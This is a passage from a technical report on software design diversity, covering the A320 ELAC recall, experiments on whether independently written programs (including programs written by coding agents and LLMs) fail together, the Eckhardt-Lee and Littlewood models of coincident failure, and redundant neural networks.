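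Powell and colleagues describe the A320's computers as self-checking against physical faults as well as design faults, so comparing the lanes should detect a corrupted value in one lane. Investigators have not publicly established why the checks did not prevent the upset, or whether the wrong command preceded the switch between computers or resulted from it. In May 2026, Daniels wrote that the NTSB was still investigating and that outsiders could only guess at the cause.

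The official documents also differ in how much they attribute to radiation. Airbus' alert names solar flares, while the NTSB's preliminary findings mention a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued in July, still lists an ELAC malfunction only as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation.

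It is also unclear who wrote the software concerned. Thales makes the ELAC, but the company told Reuters that the function in question depends on software it is not responsible for, according to a message in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, an online discussion among safety engineers. If so, a computer's manufacturer does not always write its software, so different manufacturers are not reliable evidence of different software.

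EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives on the day of Airbus' alert, before anyone had fully explained the event. Airlines had to replace L104 with the previous release, L103+, before an affected aircraft's next flight. EASA's only exception was for up to three flights without passengers, to take an aircraft to a place where mechanics could do the work. Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, reported that about 6,000 aircraft might need the fix.

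Airbus estimated three hours of labour per aircraft. On some aircraft, mechanics could load the old software, but on others they had to exchange the computers. The instructions covered both ELACs, so ELAC 1, as the spare, would have had the same vulnerability as ELAC 2, although a single particle would not normally corrupt both computers. Going back to an older release resembles the NASA proposal that Melliar-Smith reported, but in that proposal the aircraft would switch to the old program by itself during flight. EASA's directive of July 2026 still bans L104 from the affected aircraft, but now accepts later ELAC versions as well as L103+.

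## Experiments on whether separately written programs fail together

The A320's flight controls and the interlocking at Rome Termini rely on separate teams making different mistakes. In the early 1980s, some engineers justified writing second and third versions of a program by assuming that the versions would fail independently, but no experiment had properly tested this. Researchers had either assumed independence too or run experiments whose design ruled out a statistical conclusion.

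### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In 1986, John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, described an experiment that tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at Virginia and 18 at Irvine each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program was part of a simple anti-missile system. It received up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane, checked 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

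The programming problem came from an aerospace company. Knight and Leveson rewrote its specification because an earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in it. They told the students not to discuss the work and answered questions only by email. They also supplied a function that compared numbers with limited precision, so that harmless rounding differences would not count as failures. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program, because using a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them.

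Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. For each input, a program produced 241 true-or-false results: a 15-by-15 table, a list of 15, and the launch decision. A reference program that had already gone through several million tests supplied the correct results. A program failed on an input if it crashed or got any of the 241 results wrong. They estimated that the million inputs represented about twenty years of use, assuming one unusual radar event every ten minutes.

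The programs were individually good. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs. The average was 702 failures in the million. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs:

| Programs that failed on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

To find out how many such inputs chance would produce, let *p*ᵢ be the failure rate of program *i*. If the programs fail independently, the probability that none fails on a given input is

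*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇),

and the probability that exactly one fails is

*P*₁ = *P*₀ × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + … + *p*₂₇/(1 − *p*₂₇)].

The remainder, 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁, is the probability that two or more fail. At the observed failure rates, it comes to about 126 inputs per million, with a standard deviation of about 11. The actual count was ten times as high, 100.5 standard deviations above the prediction. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

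Having the same teachers doesn't explain the result, because programs from different universities also failed together. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them too. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input. In a preliminary analysis, every fault that programs had in common involved both universities.

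Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied. They claimed that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it fails to work. They advised against using it in systems on which lives depend until there was more evidence.

### The critics and the reply

Avižienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment in papers and at meetings. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results.

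Joseph considered 200 tests far too few for life-critical software and doubted the quality of the programs. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had also tested their programs themselves, and that the 200 tests served only to keep unsuitable programs out of the experiment. The programs' average failure rate of 0.0007 was also lower than any the UCLA group had published. The rate in Kelly's experiment was 0.27, though Knight and Leveson concede that his inputs may have been chosen for their difficulty.

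Avižienis and Lyu pointed to UCLA's study of a landing program written in six languages. Among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that a voter compares outputs, not faults, so the relevant measure is how often programs fail on the same input, which UCLA had not published. In their own experiment, faults in apparently unrelated parts of two programs had sometimes caused both to fail on the same input, so finding few identical faults is poor evidence that programs fail independently.

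The critics also thought the problem too small to allow much diversity, because its specification was six pages long and UCLA's was 64. Knight and Leveson replied that UCLA's was longer because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which makes programs more alike. Both problems were small by industrial standards, and both experiments used students as programmers. Knight and Leveson noted that one of their programmers had more than ten years of professional experience and still shared failures with a student who had none, but one programmer's results are weak evidence.

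Joseph questioned the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted as a failure any input on which a majority of versions failed, even if the failed versions disagreed and the voter could withhold its output. They replied that a system that produces no output has also failed. The distinction made no difference in this experiment, because two programs that get the same true-or-false result wrong necessarily agree. When the researchers repeated the vote separately for each result, the figures did not change.

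The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence, and none of the critics had data showing the opposite. But the experiment could not show how far a better development process would reduce shared failures, which was the critics' main concern.

### Sensors and flight controls

NASA's second experiment began in 1985 with twenty student teams from four universities. Their programs had to calculate an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which might have failed. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) compared single programs with voting systems. According to Knight and Leveson, the group, which included Kelly, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

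Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reports that an average triple of these programs reduced the failure rate only about fourfold compared with a single program. Between 60 and 80 per cent of the triples, depending on the operating mode, masked every failure, while about a tenth reduced the failure rate by 20 per cent or less.

Knight and Leveson's reply gives failure rates of 0.006 for a single program and 0.0002 for a triple, which implies a much larger gain, a factor of 30. If programs with a failure rate of 0.006 failed independently, the factor would be about 56. Shared failures therefore removed about half of the benefit by these figures and most of it by Bishop's. Bishop's figure deserves more weight because he describes it as a statistically unbiased estimate and wrote after NASA's results had appeared in a journal, whereas Knight and Leveson relied on an unpublished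 report.

In 2002, 34 teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong wrote programs for the same sensor problem, using a corrected specification. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, ran them on 100,000 random inputs after acceptance testing. Thirty programs never failed. The other four failed 4,731 times in total, and on 57 inputs two of them failed together. If the programs had failed independently, about 63 such inputs would be expected, so they failed together no more often than chance would predict. This is the most favourable result of these experiments, but it depends on only four faulty programs. One of them was involved in every coincident failure, and its programmers had hard-coded some results to suit a particular test.

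The University of Iowa and the aerospace company Rockwell ran a flight control experiment using a development process that Avižienis and Lyu had revised after UCLA's six-language study. According to Bishop, three of the twelve accepted programs voting together failed, on average, about 13 times less often than a single program. The factor rose to 58 when the voting system also corrected the internal state of outvoted programs. The teams asked an average of 11 questions about the specification, compared with 150 in the NASA experiment, and no faults caused by the specification remained after acceptance testing.

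These results support the critics' view that a better process reduces shared mistakes, but such a process also leaves fewer failures for the voter to mask. After a second, stricter acceptance test, eleven of the twelve programs had no known faults. Every triple would then have masked all failures, but a single program chosen at random would very probably have been faultless too. Bishop uses the formula for a vote among three versions to calculate the chance that at least two programs in a triple are fault-free. If each program has a 0.5 probability of being fault-free, the result is also 0.5, so three programs are no better than one on this measure. At 0.9, the result is 0.972, and the risk falls from 10 per cent with one program to about 3 per cent with three. Bishop concludes that diversity gives the greatest confidence when there are few faults already. His formula is pessimistic because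 it assumes that a voter can never mask the failures of two faulty programs, even if they fail on different inputs.

### Voting despite shared failures

Programming contests offer far more versions than any laboratory could pay for. *The Effectiveness of Choice of Programming Language as a Diversity Seeking Decision* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2005) used thousands of solutions from an online contest site. Pairs of unreliable programs failed almost independently, but the dependence between failures increased as the programs became more reliable. One possible reason is that poor programs contain many different mistakes, while the inputs that still make good programs fail are often difficult for everyone. If so, an experiment with poor programs will make voting look more effective than it would be in an aircraft.

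In *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997), Les Hatton argued that voting among several versions can improve reliability enough to be useful, even if the versions do not fail independently. Knight and Leveson's data support him. There are 2,925 ways to choose three of their 27 programs. When two programs fail on an input, 25 of these triples contain both and so have no correct majority. When eight fail, 588 triples have no correct majority. Over all 1,255 inputs, this gives an average of about 37 failures per million for a triple, compared with 702 for a single program.

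Voting would therefore have reduced failures by a factor of about 19. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the factor would have been over 600. Most of the theoretical gain was lost, but the remaining reduction would still be useful in many systems.

Some combinations did worse than the average. Program 2 never failed in the million tests. If an engineer had added programs 8 and 20 for safety, the system would have been worse than program 2 alone, because the other two would have outvoted it on 323 inputs. Nobody could have known this beforehand, since all three had passed their entry tests.

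As Hatton's title suggests, a developer who can pay for three programs could instead spend the money on improving one. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, only one of the university experiments up to that time had compared N-version programming with such alternatives. In that study, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind correlated failures. Those are also the faults that voting handles worst, so the finding does not settle which approach is better.

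### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs with little human help, have made additional versions much cheaper. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus used them to repeat the 1986 experiment. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language (Python, Rust or Pascal). Twelve combinations did not deliver the required program, five programs crashed and four gave wrong results in the 200 entry tests, which left 48 programs.

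On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The difference was 29 standard deviations.

Using different languages hardly helped. Within each language, two or more programs failed together on 419 inputs. If failures had been independent, the expected number would have been only 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal. The total for all languages was 429, so at least 399 of these inputs must have caused two or more programs to fail in every language. Many pairs of programs from different agents also failed on exactly the same inputs.

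Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible triples of programs. A triple failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single program, and 11,844 triples never failed. They regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Most of the 11,844 triples without failures owe little to diversity, because 10,296 of them contain at least two programs that never fail, and two such programs will outvote any third. Of these, 2,925 consist entirely of failure-free programs, and 7,371 combine two of the 27 failure-free programs with one of the 21 that sometimes fail. In the remaining 1,548 triples, voting hid the failures of two or three imperfect programs. These are about 22 per cent of the 7,000 triples that contained at least two imperfect programs.

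The drop in the average also depends heavily on one program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of all failures. The other 47 averaged 173 failures, about a third more than the average triple. Voting is good at removing a single bad program, which someone who buys one program without knowing its quality may value, but it was much less effective against the common mistakes. The 95th percentile for number of failures was 429 for single programs and 419 for triples.

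The table compares the average gain from voting in the experiments for which it is known.

| Experiment | Programs | Programs without failures or known faults | Average program's failures divided by average triple's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 6 | About 19 |
| NASA's second experiment, according to Bishop | 20 | 10 | About 4 |
| Iowa and Rockwell, first acceptance test, according to Bishop | 12 | 7 | About 13 |
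| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 27 | About 3 |

The agents produced a larger share of failure-free programs than the students in Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, but voting helped the agents' programs less because the faulty ones tended to fail together. In the 1986 experiment, 92 per cent of the inputs that caused any failure made only one program fail, and in a vote among three programs the other two can outvote it.

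### Twelve models and 224 problems

A single specification may be unusual, so a second study used many. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 224 programming-contest problems to twelve language models. Each model wrote programs in five programming languages and with three kinds of instruction: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 further tests per problem.

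They counted the tests that both programs in a pair failed and compared this count with the number expected by chance, given how many tests each program failed. About 66 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary inputs, and about 72 per cent did on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values.

Nogueira and colleagues also measured what share of the possible benefit voting achieved. They calculated how much more reliable a group of programs would be than its average member if the programs failed independently, then divided the actual improvement by this amount. A result of 1 means that voting improved reliability as much as it would have if failures were independent, and 0 means that it made no improvement.

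| How the group was formed | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| From a single model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| In a single language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| With the same kind of instruction | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| With different kinds of instruction | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The probability of passing all tests rose from 0.88 with a single program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. Using different models helped most. Asking one model for an unconventional solution made little difference, so a developer can't obtain independent versions just by changing the instructions.

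The choice of models mattered too. The pair with the fewest shared failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. However, no combination was more reliable than the best model alone, so a developer who knew which model was best would have paid for voting without gaining reliability. Groups of programs from the most reliable pair, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, solved a problem completely with a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for GPT-OSS alone.

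This seems less encouraging than the threefold reduction that Ron and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. By that standard, voting also brought a modest gain in Ron and colleagues' study, where 56 per cent of programs and 68 per cent of triples were flawless.

The contest results may not apply to the latest models. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest ones, partly because of the cost, and found that stronger models shared fewer failures with other models. They also excluded problems that were very easy or very hard for an earlier set of AI-written programs. Their estimate of how often programs would fail together by chance treats all tests of the same type as equally difficult, so some of the excess shared failures come from tests that are hard for all the programs. Those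 failures still make voting less useful, because voting doesn't help when most of the programs fail the same test.

### The mistakes that programs share

Unclear specifications were a major cause of shared failures in many early experiments. In one German study of reactor protection, they accounted for only 12 of 104 faults overall, but for 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Bishop explains that testing had already removed design and coding faults. In a European project with experienced programmers in England, Norway and Finland, every remaining fault came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of these faults affected only one program and two affected two programs, so an unclear requirement does not always mislead every programmer.

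*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 different faults in twenty programs, seven of which were similar across programs. Most of these seven faults were trivial, and proper testing could easily have found them. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

A clear specification doesn't prevent people from making the same mathematical mistake. In the 1986 experiment, several students had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line by calculating the angle between them. They remembered that an angle of 0 degrees means a straight line but forgot that 180 degrees does too. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 inputs that the second did. The effects differed because the rest of each program was different.

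The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the coding agents' programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the one through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, these programs wrongly report that the points do not fit. This mistake affected two of the fifteen conditions and caused most of the shared failures, in all three languages. Ron and colleagues attribute most errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks more like a mistake in geometry.

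Angles caused difficulties in both experiments because the function that compared numbers had limited precision. If it treats two numbers as equal when they differ by less than one part in a million, for example, it can distinguish an angle of 0.05 degrees from one of 0.08 degrees, but not their cosines. Four students compared cosines and failed on borderline inputs. Some of the agents' programs instead measured the angle on the other side of the corner, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with this function. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults in their experiment came from the specification, but Ron and colleagues found its rule for angles ambiguous. If they are right, the specification was still ambiguous even though researchers had already corrected it after one experiment.

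Some mistakes in the sensor problem also recurred 17 years later. The specification required programs to keep only the lowest 12 bits of each sensor reading. Eleven of NASA's 20 teams forgot this during development, as did four of the 34 teams in Hong Kong. Teams in both experiments also made mistakes in the display routine, which was one of the easiest parts. Cai and colleagues suspect that programmers paid too little attention to it.

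Programs can fail together even when their mistakes are unrelated. One cause is what Bishop calls error masking. If an output is true when any of several conditions is true, a mistake in one condition shows only when the others are all false. If the others are all false on a tenth of inputs, and two programs have unrelated mistakes that each affect 1 per cent of inputs, each program visibly fails on one input in 1,000. If these failures were independent, both programs would fail on one input in a million. They both fail on one in 100,000, ten times as often, because the same inputs expose both mistakes.

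The missile problem has many such conditions, and Bishop estimates that masking could multiply its coincident failures by ten or even a hundred. Masking may explain part of Knight and Leveson's result and make their problem close to a worst case. But masking of unrelated errors is unlikely to explain why program 20 failed on every input where program 8 failed. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a more general theory in 1985, which predicts dependent failures whenever some inputs are harder than others.

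A language model's tendency to repeat certain mistakes is another source of shared failures. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same mistake. They judged whether cells in a grid were connected by using overall quantities, such as the grid's size, without examining its layout. Another 254 programs ran out of time on large inputs because they used a slow method. Four of the twelve models wrote 209 of these programs, while the strongest models avoided the mistake.

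## The mathematics of failing together

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed how separately written programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others.

### The difficulty of an input

If thousands of teams each wrote the warehouse robot's turning routine and all the programs received the same input *x*, the share of programs that failed would be the difficulty of that input, θ(*x*). A turn from 90 to 120 degrees has a difficulty close to 0. A turn from 359 degrees to 1 degree is harder, because some teams would forget that compass headings return to 0 at north.

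Measuring θ in this way would be too expensive. The difficulty function θ(*x*) is the probability, before a team has written its program, that the program will fail on *x*. A finished program has no difficulty function of its own, since it either fails on a given input or does not. The function depends on how the teams work, so including the turn from 359 to 1 as an example in the specification would lower the difficulty of that input.

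E[θ] is the average difficulty, weighted by how often each input occurs in use. It is the probability that a randomly produced version fails on a random input.

Now suppose that two teams work separately. On a particular input *x*, each program fails with probability θ(*x*), and one team's result has no effect on the other's, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging this over all inputs gives

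P(both fail) = E[θ²].

The variance of θ measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. Its definition is Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])², and therefore

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

An engineer who assumed independence would calculate only (E[θ])² and leave out the variance. The variance is zero only if all inputs that occur in use are equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, and separately written versions fail together more often, on average, than independence predicts.

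Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains the result by what one failure implies about the conditions the software is facing. If one version of a flight control program fails, the aircraft is more likely to be landing in severe wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, than cruising in calm air. The other version has to handle the same conditions, so it is also more likely to fail than usual, even if the teams that wrote the two versions worked separately.

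Whether the programs fail independently depends on how much the difficulty varies between inputs, not on how high it is. If every input had a difficulty of 0.6, the programs would be useless, but they would fail independently. Programs that almost always work but have trouble with a few inputs do not fail independently.

### One hard input in a hundred

Suppose 1 per cent of the robot's turns cross north and have a difficulty of 0.05, and all other turns have a difficulty of 0. A single version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025.

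For a majority vote among three versions, the formula for two or more failures applies only to the hard inputs. It gives 3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³ = 0.00725 on those inputs, or 0.0000725 over all inputs.

| Failures per million inputs | If failures were independent | With 1% hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 500 | 500 |
| Both of two versions | 0.25 | 25 |
| At least two of three versions | 0.75 | 72.5 |

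Two versions fail together 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, so the vote reduces failures by a factor of about 7 instead of 667.

The factor of 100 comes from the rarity of the hard inputs. If a share *h* of inputs is hard, all with the same difficulty *d*, and the rest never cause a failure, both versions fail together with probability *hd*². Assuming independence gives (*hd*)², which is too low by a factor of 1/*h*, whatever the value of *d*. This factor grows as the hard inputs become rarer.

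Testing can have this effect. Suppose the other 99 per cent of turns had a difficulty of 0.001, and testing removed all of those failures but none on hard inputs. A single version would improve from 1,490 failures per million to 500, while coincident failures would only fall from 26 per million to 25. Popov and Littlewood studied this trade-off, in which testing makes versions more reliable but less diverse, in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. The pattern also fits the contest programs that van der Meulen and Revilla examined, in which dependence grew as the programs became more reliable.

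Adding versions can partly compensate for the tendency to fail together. Eckhardt and Lee calculated an example with a range of difficulties they thought reasonable, in which the average version failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000 and the hardest inputs had a difficulty of 0.1. A vote among five versions reduced failures by a factor of about 100, whereas the factor would have been more than 100,000 if the versions had failed independently. Reducing the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 versions, instead of the five needed if failures were independent.

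Adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely on inputs with a difficulty above 0.5. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, the failure rate was lowest with seven versions and rose when more were added.

### When teams use different methods

The theory so far covers teams that all draw on the same range of methods, so one difficulty function describes them all. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended it to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages, tests or algorithms.

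Let θ₁(*x*) be the difficulty of an input for teams that use one method and θ₂(*x*) its difficulty for teams that use another. On a given input, a version from each method fails with probability θ₁(*x*)θ₂(*x*). Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance, Cov(θ₁, θ₂), is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if those inputs tend to be easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than independence predicts. When both methods have the same difficulty function, the covariance equals that function's variance, and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

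For example, a developer might tell one team to subtract the headings and another to treat them as arrows. Turns across north are hard for the first team, while half turns might be hard for the second, because the angle between two opposite arrows does not show which way to turn. Suppose half turns are also 1 per cent of inputs, with a difficulty of 0.05 for the arrow method, and no input is hard for both methods. At least one of the difficulties is then 0 on every input, so the versions never fail together. The covariance is −0.00000025, which exactly cancels the probability of joint failure under independence.

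This depends on almost no inputs being hard for both methods. The next table shows what happens if some are.

| Hard inputs that the methods share | Coincident failures per million inputs | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | 100 times as many |
| 50% | 12.5 | 50 times as many |
| 10% | 2.5 | 10 times as many |
| 1% | 0.25 | The same |
| None | 0 | None |

Methods that share only half of their hard inputs fail together half as often as methods that share them all. But to fail together as rarely as independent methods would, they can share no more than 1 per cent of those inputs. A mistake in the requirements could easily cause more overlap than that. If the warehouse map measures angles anticlockwise and the specification omits this, the subtraction and arrow methods will both give wrong turns.

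Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, see no way to justify assuming negative covariance for a real system. Estimating the covariance takes many programs from each method, and a real project has only two or three programs in all. They report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted faults, but they call the latter case rather contrived.

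A more modest argument also supports using different methods. Because (θ₁ − θ₂)² is never negative, E[θ₁θ₂] cannot exceed the average of E[θ₁²] and E[θ₂²]. So if pairs built with either method alone are equally good on average, a mixed pair is at least as good on average. Littlewood therefore treats identical difficulty functions as the worst case.

The argument no longer holds if one method is much worse. Suppose the arrow method had a difficulty of 0.3 on its hard inputs, and half of these were also hard for subtraction. A mixed pair would fail together on 0.005 × 0.05 × 0.3 of inputs, or 75 per million. Two subtraction programs would fail together on only 25 per million, even though they share the same hard inputs. To choose between the pairs, a developer would need to know both how reliable the methods are and how far their hard inputs overlap. Littlewood and colleagues point out that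 such figures are usually missing.

They also warn that mixing equally reliable methods can make a majority vote worse. Suppose ramps, wet floors and glass doors each account for one input in 1,000 and never occur together. All programs from method A fail on ramps and wet floors, all from method B on wet floors and glass doors, and all from method C on glass doors and ramps. Any single program fails on two inputs in 1,000. But if one program from each method votes, two of the three fail in each situation, so the system loses its correct majority on three inputs in 1,000. With three programs from method A, it would lose that majority on only two.

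A pair with one version from method A and one from method B would fail together on one input in 1,000, and only on wet floors. This helps if one working version is enough, as in a reactor protection system where either of two channels can shut the plant down.

### Unrelated faults behind one output

Some coincident failures depend more on how a program combines its intermediate results than on what programmers find difficult. Bishop describes an experiment on early versions of the reactor protection programs from England, Norway and Finland, in which researchers could switch individual faults on and off. For each pair of faults, they divided the actual rate of coincident failures by the rate expected if the faults caused failures independently.

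Two groups of pairs had similar ratios, although their faults, input data and failure rates had little in common. Error masking caused the similarity. Within each group, the faults affected the same one-bit output, which the program set to 1 if any of several conditions was true, so an error in one condition showed only when all the others were false.

Suppose the warehouse robot must drive slowly if it carries a load, the floor slopes or a person is near, and that none of these conditions holds in 5 per cent of control cycles. One version sometimes detects a slope that is not there, and the other sometimes detects a person who is not there. These false detections make the output wrong only in that 5 per cent of cycles. Even if the false detections occur independently, both versions therefore give wrong outputs together 20 times as often as they would if their wrong outputs were independent.

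The ratio is 1/P₀, where P₀ is the share of cycles in which all the conditions are false. The error rates cancel out, which is why faults with very different failure rates had similar ratios in the experiment. This matches the formula 1/*h* for hard inputs, because cycles in which nothing hides an error have the same effect as hard inputs.

Here, the robot only drives slowly without a reason, but masking can also hide more serious errors. Bishop expects masking to some extent in every program, because it can occur whenever a calculation reduces many values to fewer, such as by taking a maximum or choosing between two branches. Designers could reduce its effect by having the versions compare the individual conditions at a cross-check point before combining them. The voter could then correct the false slope and the false person separately.

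Some pairs of faults in the experiment also never caused a coincident failure, because one program's wrong output was always 1 and the other's was always 0. If one version of the robot's program errs only by choosing slow when the robot should be fast, and the other errs only by choosing fast when it should be slow, they cannot both be wrong in the same cycle. A comparator would therefore catch every one of these errors.

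Unrelated faults can also cause coincident failures without masking. In NASA's sensor experiment, two dissimilar faults affected the module that identifies broken sensors. Bishop explains that both were likely to show when a sensor's status changed, which would cause a burst of simultaneous failures in both versions.

### The same wrong answer or two different ones

The difficulty function counts every failure alike, whether or not the wrong outputs match. Eckhardt and Lee chose this deliberately because they had critical systems such as flight controls in mind, and assumed that these have no safe state to fall back on if the voter finds no agreement. For a robot that can stop safely, the probability that both versions fail is only an upper limit on the probability that they produce the same wrong output.

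In the example with turns across north, two versions fail together on 25 inputs per million. If all the failures come from forgetting that the compass starts again at 0, both versions calculate −358, and a comparator accepts it. If the failures instead come from five equally common mistakes, each with a different wrong result, two failed versions match only one time in five. The difficulty function is the same in both cases, but in the second the comparator misses only 5 coincident failures per million and detects the other 20.

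Arlat and colleagues' model in *Dependability Modeling and Evaluation of Software Fault-Tolerant Systems* assumes that related faults cause similar wrong results, which the voter accepts, while independent faults cause distinct ones, which it can detect. Single-bit outputs are an exception, because two wrong bits always match, even if they come from unrelated faults.

### One pair and the average pair

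All the probabilities derived from the difficulty function are averages over the programs that teams might have written. A developer has one particular pair, which may be much better or worse than average.

A difficulty of 0.05 on turns across north could mean that one team in 20 forgets about north, and that its program fails on every such turn. In one pair out of 400, both teams would have made this mistake, and their programs would fail together on 10,000 inputs per million. The other 399 pairs would never fail together, so no pair would have the average rate of 25 per million. The same difficulty could also mean that every program fails on its own random 5 per cent of these turns, in which case nearly every pair would be close to the average.

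In the case of the forgetful teams, a second version protects against a bad program. Each program has a 1 in 20 chance of being bad, but the chance that both programs in a pair are bad is only 1 in 400. The average alone does not show this advantage.

A developer cannot tell from the average which kind of pair they have. In *Estimating bounds on the reliability of diverse systems*, Popov and his co-authors try to use what is known about the particular versions. One way to do this, described by Littlewood and colleagues, is to test each version separately on different classes of input. Suppose turns that cross north make up 1 per cent of all turns, and tests show that each of two programs fails on 5 per cent of them and never on other turns. Multiplying the two failure rates within each class, and weighting the results by how often each class occurs, gives 25 coincident failures per million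 turns. Multiplying the overall failure rates would give only 0.25.

Littlewood and colleagues suggest that a regulator should not accept a claim of fewer joint failures than the calculation by class gives. They expect the true number to be higher in most cases, because some turns across north are probably harder than others. In this example, the number could range from 0, if the programs fail on different turns, to 500 per million, if they fail on the same ones.

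## Neural networks as redundant versions

A second neural network is cheaper to develop than a second program because a developer can reuse the same tools and training images. But this reuse can cause both networks to make the same mistakes. Fumio Machida of the University of Tsukuba proposed N-version machine learning in 2019, and researchers have since tested it on tasks such as reading traffic signs and finding objects in camera images.

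### What developers can vary

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels people attached to example pictures. Developers can change several parts of this process to get a different version.

| What differs | Example | What the versions still share |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Training starts from different random numbers | Architecture, pictures and labels |
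| Architecture | The networks have different layers and connections | Pictures and labels, often also a pretrained model |
| Training data | Each network learns from half of the pictures | Labelling rules and the places where the cameras drove |
| Labels | A second group of people labels the pictures | The pictures and often the instructions |
| Input processing | One network receives a rotated copy of the image | The camera and the scene |
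| Sensor | One network uses a camera, the other a laser scanner | The scene, and usually the clock and the calibration |

A pretrained model is a network already trained on a large, general collection of images. If two developers start from the same pretrained model, their versions may inherit its mistakes even if the developers never exchange code.

Changing only the initial weights seems to do little to make errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares two language models that judge other models' answers and differ only in the random seed used in training. The correlation between their errors was 0.36 to 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Between different models it averaged 0.24. The second judge added only about a tenth as much as an independent one would have.

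A drawback of splitting the data is that each network learns from fewer examples. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, trained two networks on 30,000 handwritten digits each. Alone, the networks recognised 99.42 and 99.56 per cent of the test images. Adding their outputs increased accuracy to 99.57 per cent, but a single network trained on all 60,000 digits reached 99.58 per cent.

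They also rotated eleven images of the digit 8 that one network had misread. The network read each image correctly at some angle, and ten of them at about 340 degrees. Processing the input differently can therefore correct a wrong answer, but a vehicle could not determine in advance which version of the image would give the right one.

### Training data as a shared specification

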